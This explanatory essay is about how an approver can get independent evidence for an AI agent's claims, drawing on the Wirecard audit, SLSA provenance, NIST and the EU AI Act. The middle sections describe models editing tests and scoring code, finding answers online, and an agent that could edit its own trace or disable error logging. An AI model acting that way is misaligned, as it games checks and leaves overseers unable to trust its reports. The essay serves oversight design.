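People with first-hand knowledge told the Financial Times that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not check with OCBC, the Singapore bank said to hold Wirecard's money. According to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020).

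The sources for the screenshots are anonymous, but named investigators found gaps that fit their account. Wirecard's supervisory board hired another firm, KPMG, to investigate press allegations. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) states that the firm had not received account statements or bank confirmations for the escrow accounts for 2016 to 2018. "For 2016 to 2018, there was just nothing," its lead investigator told German MPs, according to the NZ Herald. An investigator for the German parliament examined EY's files on the 2018 audit. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*, he concluded that EY seemed to have validated Wirecard's Asian revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the trustee and Wirecard's business partners.

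EY once received a true answer. In March 2016 it wrote to the trustee to confirm the balances, and the trustee replied that it had held no money for Wirecard at the end of 2015, although the accounts showed about €150 million. EY then asked Wirecard to explain. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that Wirecard's head of accounting answered that the trustee had meant only "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would surely follow. The trustee sent Wirecard that confirmation the same day, and told EY that it held the money after all.

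EY raised the contradiction with the party whose claim was in doubt, and that party produced new evidence. An approver can make the same mistake by asking an agent to resolve a failed check, because the agent may rewrite the check before she next sees it.

A former Wirecard executive, who was both a defendant and the main witness at trial, testified that in later years he created fake bank statements and confirmations in the trustee's name. Wirecard passed them to the trustee, which sent them to EY. If that is true, the documents came from an outside address, but Wirecard had written them. A rule that evidence must arrive from a third party would not have caught this, but checking who wrote it might have. His testimony doesn't settle who forged what. A Munich court later voided Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 without needing to decide whether particular confirmations were forged, according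 to BTW Media.

EY has said the fraud deceived it and that its auditors worked professionally and in good faith. It argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. The German audit regulator found the audits grossly negligent, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). The regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on new listed audit clients in Germany for two years. EY dropped its appeal but said it disagreed with some of the findings. The current AS 2310 is a US standard and newer than these audits, so it is useful for comparison but does not define what EY owed Wirecard's investors.

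### Records that a platform keeps

Software developers have a similar problem when they install a package (a finished program ready for use). They usually can't tell whether someone built it from the published source code or added something else. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for evidence about this. Its main form of evidence is provenance, a record of where and how a build platform turned source code into a package.

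The specification distinguishes the platform from its tenant, the developer who uses it. At the higher levels the platform has to write the record, because the tenant is the party whose work the record describes. The levels in SLSA's *Build* track differ in how hard it is for the tenant to interfere:

| Level | Requirement | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
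| L2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from the tenant's code | Tampering during the build |

An L1 record is trivial to forge. At L2, the tenant may supply certain fields, such as the list of other packages the build used. At L3, the platform must generate or verify every field except the names and digests (short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents) of the finished files. This exception adds little risk, because a tenant who wanted the platform's record to cover a particular file could write a build that copies it.

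Someone also has to read the record. Under SLSA, the user should check the signature, confirm that she trusts the platform, and compare the source and settings with values she expected beforehand. If she takes the expected values from the record, she will find no mismatch.

SLSA also states that L3 does not protect against a malicious insider at the platform and that no level covers the quality of the code. If an agent writes a faulty program, L3 provenance can prove that the platform built exactly that program.

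A harness could sign the trace's record of each tool call with a key that the agent's commands cannot read. Without such protection, the trace may be less reliable than an approver assumes. If the harness runs on a developer's laptop and saves the trace as an ordinary file, an agent with permission to edit files there could edit the trace too.

Control AU-9 in NIST's catalogue of security controls requires an organisation to protect its audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Optional additions include write-once media, storage on a physically separate system, and approval by two people before anyone deletes a record. NIST warns that people with privileged access to a system can undermine the records it keeps about them. An agent with administrator rights could do the same.

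Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. But the article does not require that the system be unable to alter its own log.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The system's design must let them understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions.

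Neither article's requirements are in force yet for these systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many coding agents will not be classed as high-risk.

These audit standards, software specifications and laws show how other fields keep the party under examination away from the evidence, and an approval system could borrow from them. But none of them was written to govern agents that justify their own actions, and a product can comply with all of them and still show the approver the agent's rationale.

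### Tests that an agent can game

A test result looks like the kind of evidence that an agent cannot shape, particularly if a program calculates the score. Researchers who test AI models have learned to be careful about this. NIST has collected examples of models that passed by a route the evaluators did not intend:

- METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, saw models modify the tests or the scoring code, or get hold of an answer used to check their work.
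- Scale AI, a company that also tests models, caught some of them looking up benchmark answers online. Scores fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.
- Users of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming faults, found agents searching the project's history for later versions of the code, which could contain the repair.
- Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that nobody could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

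These models influenced their results in different ways. Editing the scoring code alters the evidence. Finding the repair in the project's history leaves the test and its score untouched but changes the conditions, so the test no longer measures whether the agent can find the fault itself. That matters less to an approver who only wants a working program, since a copied repair may work just as well.

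NIST defines cheating by what the test's designer intended, regardless of what the model understood. This definition also works for an approver. If an agent special-cases the inputs in a test file, she can't infer from the pass how the code handles other inputs, even if the agent honestly thought she only wanted a pass.

In June 2026, METR published estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours for the same runs, depending on how METR scored those in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust. A person had to look at how the model passed and decide whether the pass counted.

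An approver can take away some of the agent's control over the evidence by keeping the tests where the agent cannot change them and hiding some of them from it. A separate system can then run all the tests on a fresh copy of the finished program. The approver should also review any changes the agent made to existing tests, since even a legitimate change can be the reason the program passes.

### Deleting a table after a migration

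In a hypothetical case, a shop has asked an agent to move its customer records into a new database table. The agent then asks to delete the old table and gives this reason: "All 4,000 customers are in the new table. Nothing has read the old one since March, a backup exists and all 212 tests pass, so removing it is safe."

The approver is an engineer who looks after the shop's databases. For each claim, she can ask what evidence the agent has offered and what could replace it.

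| Claim | Agent's evidence | Independent replacement | Still unproved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All customers are in the new table | Both tables have 4,000 rows | A separate job compares every record with a copy made before the migration | Whether the original records were right |
| Nothing has read the old table since March | A search of the code for the table's name | The database's own access log for the whole period | Uses before the log begins, or rarer than it covers |
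| A backup exists | The location of a file the agent made | A trial restore of a copy that the agent cannot reach | Whether that copy will still exist when someone needs it |
| All tests pass | The agent's own test run | A separate system runs earlier tests with the old table absent | Anything the tests do not cover |
| Removal is safe | The four claims above | None | The judgement itself |

She starts with the backup. The shop's backup service made it just before the migration, under an account the agent cannot use, and the shop stopped changes to customer records during the migration. She restores the backup on a separate server. The restore works, which shows that the shop has a usable backup and gives her a baseline the agent could not have edited. If she compared the new table with the old one instead, an agent with access to both could have changed either one to make them match.

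A job she wrote earlier now compares every customer in the new table with the restored copy. Both have 4,000 rows, as the agent wrote, but 12 customers appear twice in the new table and another 12 are missing, because the migration script stopped halfway and restarted in the wrong place. The agent's row count was accurate, but it did not show that every customer was there. She refuses the deletion and sends the agent the result. After the agent repairs the table, she runs the comparison again and finds no differences. The agent could not have passed by fixing only some of the rows, because the job checks all of them.

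The test results also fail on relevance, because the agent ran all 212 tests while the old table existed. A program that still depended on that table would have passed. The separate system reruns the pre-migration versions of the tests on a copy of the database without the old table, and they pass.

The access log supports only part of the remaining claim, the one about March. It covers June to October and shows no reads in that time except the agent's own. A tax report that runs every January would not appear in it, and the agent's search of the code would miss a report that somebody keeps in a spreadsheet outside the project.

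More checking will not settle that today, so she approves renaming the table instead of deleting it. If a forgotten program still needs the table, that program will fail visibly, and she can restore the name in seconds. She schedules the deletion for February, after the January reports have run. Before then, somebody still has to decide whether the law requires the shop to keep the old records, which none of this evidence covers.

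The harness should also look up which database the command will reach and list anything else that would disappear with the table, such as saved reports that depend on it.

### Cost, judgement and control

Building and using these checks takes far longer than reading one sentence and clicking "yes". Suppose the comparison job and the trial restore take 20 hours to build, and each use takes 10 minutes of the engineer's time. Suppose also that 5% of deletion requests are bad, the checks reveal 90% of those, and a wrongly deleted table takes 40 hours to repair. The checks then save an expected 0.05 × 0.9 × 2,400 = 108 minutes of repairs per request, or 98 minutes after subtracting the engineer's time. They aren't worth building for one deletion, but by the 13th request they should have saved more time than they took.

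For a similar reason, SLSA recommends putting effort into securing a few shared platforms and then verifying their many products automatically. Auditors also collect more evidence where the risk is greater. An approver can reserve independent checks for actions that are hard to undo, and can make more actions reversible. Renaming the table, for example, took almost no effort and removed most of the danger.

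The second difficulty is work that no automatic check can grade, such as a market analysis or the design of a new program. A platform can prove which sources the agent opened, but not that it understood them. Auditors face a similar problem when a company relies on a specialist, for example to value a mine. Under AS 1105, they must test the company data the specialist used and evaluate the specialist's assumptions and methods. They need more persuasive evidence if the company can influence the specialist. By the same logic, an approver should discount a favourable review from a subagent that the acting agent briefed.

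She can also judge a sample herself, provided that she chooses it. If a share *q* of the items in a large batch is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one faulty item is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 10% of the items are faulty, a random sample of 22 has a 90% chance of including at least one faulty item, though she still has to recognise the fault when she sees it. If 1% are faulty, she needs a sample of 230. The calculation does not hold for examples the agent picked, and AS 1105 similarly bars auditors from projecting results from hand-picked items to the rest. Sampling therefore works well for 5,000 product descriptions but badly for a single strategy paper, which she has to read herself or ask another expert to read.

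The hardest case is an agent that controls the system being measured. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce the number of errors on its website and lets it change any setting on the server. The agent could repair the faults or switch off the part of the server that records errors, and either would bring the count to zero. If it switched off the recording, the log would still be authentic and unedited, and a direct check of the server's state would show the same misleading number.

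A separate machine could visit the website as a customer would and record what fails. This works as long as the agent has no access to the machine and cannot recognise its visits. If the agent also has administrator rights over the monitoring, neither system provides independent evidence, just as SLSA's highest build level offers no protection once someone has taken over the build platform. Better checks at the approval point cannot fix this, because the permissions the company gave the agent already let it alter the evidence.
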